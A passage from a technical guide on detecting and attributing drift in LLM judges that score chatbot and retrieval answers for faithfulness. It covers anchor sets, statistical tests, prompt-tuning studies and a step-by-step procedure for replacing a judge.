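Li tested the method on general chatbot responses and on summaries, in simulated streams of 1,200 items with a change after the 300th. To imitate a silent update, the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The size of the anchor set and how often the judge scored from it made a large difference:

| Anchors | One scored after every | Caught, responses | Caught, summaries |
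|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Even the perfect result was slow, with a typical delay of about 500 items. No run attributed the change to the system, but this was partly because a more lenient judge can't set off an alarm for falling scores.

A stricter prompt was a harder test because it also lowered the live scores. On the chatbot responses, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 29 of 120 runs with a 50-item wait for the anchors and in 10 with a 300-item wait. On summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more, it made no such errors with the 300-item wait. The system had also got worse in half of these runs, but Li still counts attributing the drop to the judge as correct in that half.

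Summaries had a separate score for accuracy, the quality closest to faithfulness. The new model raised this score by 0.03 and the stricter prompt lowered it by 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each changed every other summary score more. A team that scores faithfulness may therefore need more anchors to detect drift than one that scores general quality.

The method can miss drift that affects only one topic, because it pools all the anchors. The human labels can also go out of date if the team changes its definition of support.

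A team that scores in weekly batches can take the simpler approach of scoring the whole anchor set each week and running the paired test. The test needs a stricter threshold than 5%, which would give a 93% chance of at least one false alarm over a year of weekly tests. Dividing 5% by 52 gives a threshold of about 0.1%, which keeps that chance below 5%.

### An average falls from 4.3 to 4.0

Suppose the library's average faithfulness score was 4.3 last month and is 4.0 this month. The team scores its 200 anchor answers again. Here are two possible results:

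| | Last month | This month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live answers | 4.30 | 4.00 | −0.30 |
| Anchors, if the judge is steady | 3.60 | 3.58 | −0.02 |
| Anchors, if the judge has drifted | 3.60 | 3.32 | −0.28 |

If the changes for individual anchors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the mean change across 200 anchors is 0.5 ÷ √200 = 0.035. A fall of 0.02 in the mean could easily be due to chance, but a fall of 0.28 is eight standard errors.

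If the anchors are steady, the team should look at what else changed, such as the answering model, the search, the documents or the questions. It should also have people label a random sample of this month's claims, because the judge may score old answers as before and still make more mistakes on a new kind of answer.

If the anchors have fallen too, the judge explains at least part of the drop. Subtracting 0.28 from 0.30 would be too simple, because the anchors include extra bad answers and the judge may have changed more on those. The better test is to have this month's judge score last month's stored answers. Suppose they now average 4.02:

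> total change: 4.00 − 4.30 = −0.30
>
> due to the judge: 4.02 − 4.30 = −0.28
>
> due to the answers: 4.00 − 4.02 = −0.02

Nearly all of the drop came from the judge. If last month's answers had averaged 4.15 instead, the judge and the answers would each account for half of it. The team can use the same method to split a change in the share of answers that score 1 or 2.

A steady live average can also hide drift. If the system gets worse while the judge becomes more lenient, the average may stay at 4.3 from one month to the next, so the team should score the anchors even when nothing looks wrong.

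The average score on the anchors can also stay the same when the judge changes, because false positives and false negatives can cancel out. The team should track sensitivity and specificity separately. It should also run the anchors twice, once with stored claims and once with newly extracted ones. If only the second run's results change, the claim extractor has drifted.

The number of anchors depends on the smallest shift that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting it with one test at the 5% level, the team needs about:

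> (2.8 × standard deviation of the changes ÷ shift)²

With a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting a shift of 0.3 takes 22 anchors, and detecting a shift of 0.1 takes 196. A stricter threshold for weekly tests raises both numbers.

### When a fixed judge meets different answers

Kleinkop and colleagues tested whether rewriting the judge's prompt could keep its scores in line with human scores as the conversations changed. Their judges rated shop-assistant conversations in German and English for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and people had already scored each one from 1 to 5. Every stream had 500 conversation turns, and the mix of human scores changed abruptly after the 214th. Software periodically used the human scores so far to improve the prompt.

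The updates helped, but they also tied the prompt to recent cases. One method rewrote only the scoring rubric. These are its results with GPT-5.4 nano as the judge, on streams that began with low-scoring conversations:

| Period | Error compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|
| Before the change | 58% lower |
| Just after the change | 12% higher |
| After the last update | 25% lower |

The original prompt's error seems to have fallen from about 0.8 to 0.6 points after the change, based on the published figures. Much of the drift in these streams therefore came from the tuning. Other methods performed better after the change, but none was best for both judge models.

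Updating the prompt when recent errors rose, instead of on a fixed schedule, reduced the rubric method's average error from 0.53 to 0.47. But the experiment supplied a correct human score immediately after every turn, which a real team wouldn't have. Kleinkop and colleagues don't consider the method ready for production.

For a faithfulness judge, the safer approach is to add labelled examples of the new kind of answer and keep the existing examples. If the judge misreads tables, the team can revise the rubric, then test it on unseen tables and on the existing anchors. A revision that helps with tables but makes the judge miss invented fees isn't an improvement. Revising the rubric also changes the judge configuration, so the anchor scores need a new baseline.

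### Replacing a judge

A team may replace its judge because the provider is retiring it, it has drifted, or a better one is available. The team should run the old and new judges in parallel for a while, since a small anchor set can give a poor estimate of how much live scores will change.

1. **Freeze everything else.** Keep the rubric, extractor and answering system the same during the comparison, so that any difference comes from the judge.
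2. **Score the anchors twice with each judge.** The repeat runs show how often each judge changes its own labels.
3. **Look for a broken judge.** Reject the candidate if it gives nearly every claim the same label or misses many more of the known bad claims. A reworded prompt may help, but it needs its own test.
4. **Compare both judges with the human labels.** Work out the new judge's sensitivity and specificity, and repeat the altered-passage and rewrite tests. The new judge may disagree with the old one because it is more accurate.
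5. **Run both on live answers.** Two to four weeks on the same random sample is a reasonable start. The old judge's scores stay official, and nobody acts on the new ones yet.
6. **Read the disagreements.** People label a sample of the claims on which the judges differ without seeing either verdict. They also label some on which the judges agree, because both can be wrong.
7. **Decide what to do with old scores.** If the new judge mainly has different error rates, the team can correct each judge's support rate with its own rates. If it passes different claims, the team should rescore stored answers before comparing individual answers or systems. A conversion table won't work for capped scores, because a 2 may mean that the context supports few claims or contradicts one.
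8. **Switch on a recorded date.** Raise the first part of the version number, reset the alarm thresholds and mark the change on every chart. Store the new judge's anchor scores as the baseline.
9. **Keep the old judge available for a few weeks.** The team can then go back if the new one fails on a kind of answer that the trial didn't include.

If the old judge has already drifted, the team can't recover its earlier behaviour by running it again. The team can still use its current scores in the fifth step to measure how far it has drifted, but the stored labels from before the drift should be the reference for old results.

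Sometimes the old judge becomes unavailable before a team can run it alongside the new one, as Sonnet 4 did in the essay study. The team can then compare the new judge's labels with the old judge's stored labels for the anchors and for last month's answers. It can't measure how much the old judge varied between runs unless it kept a repeat run from the same day, so it's worth scoring the anchors twice and storing both runs whenever a team adopts a judge.
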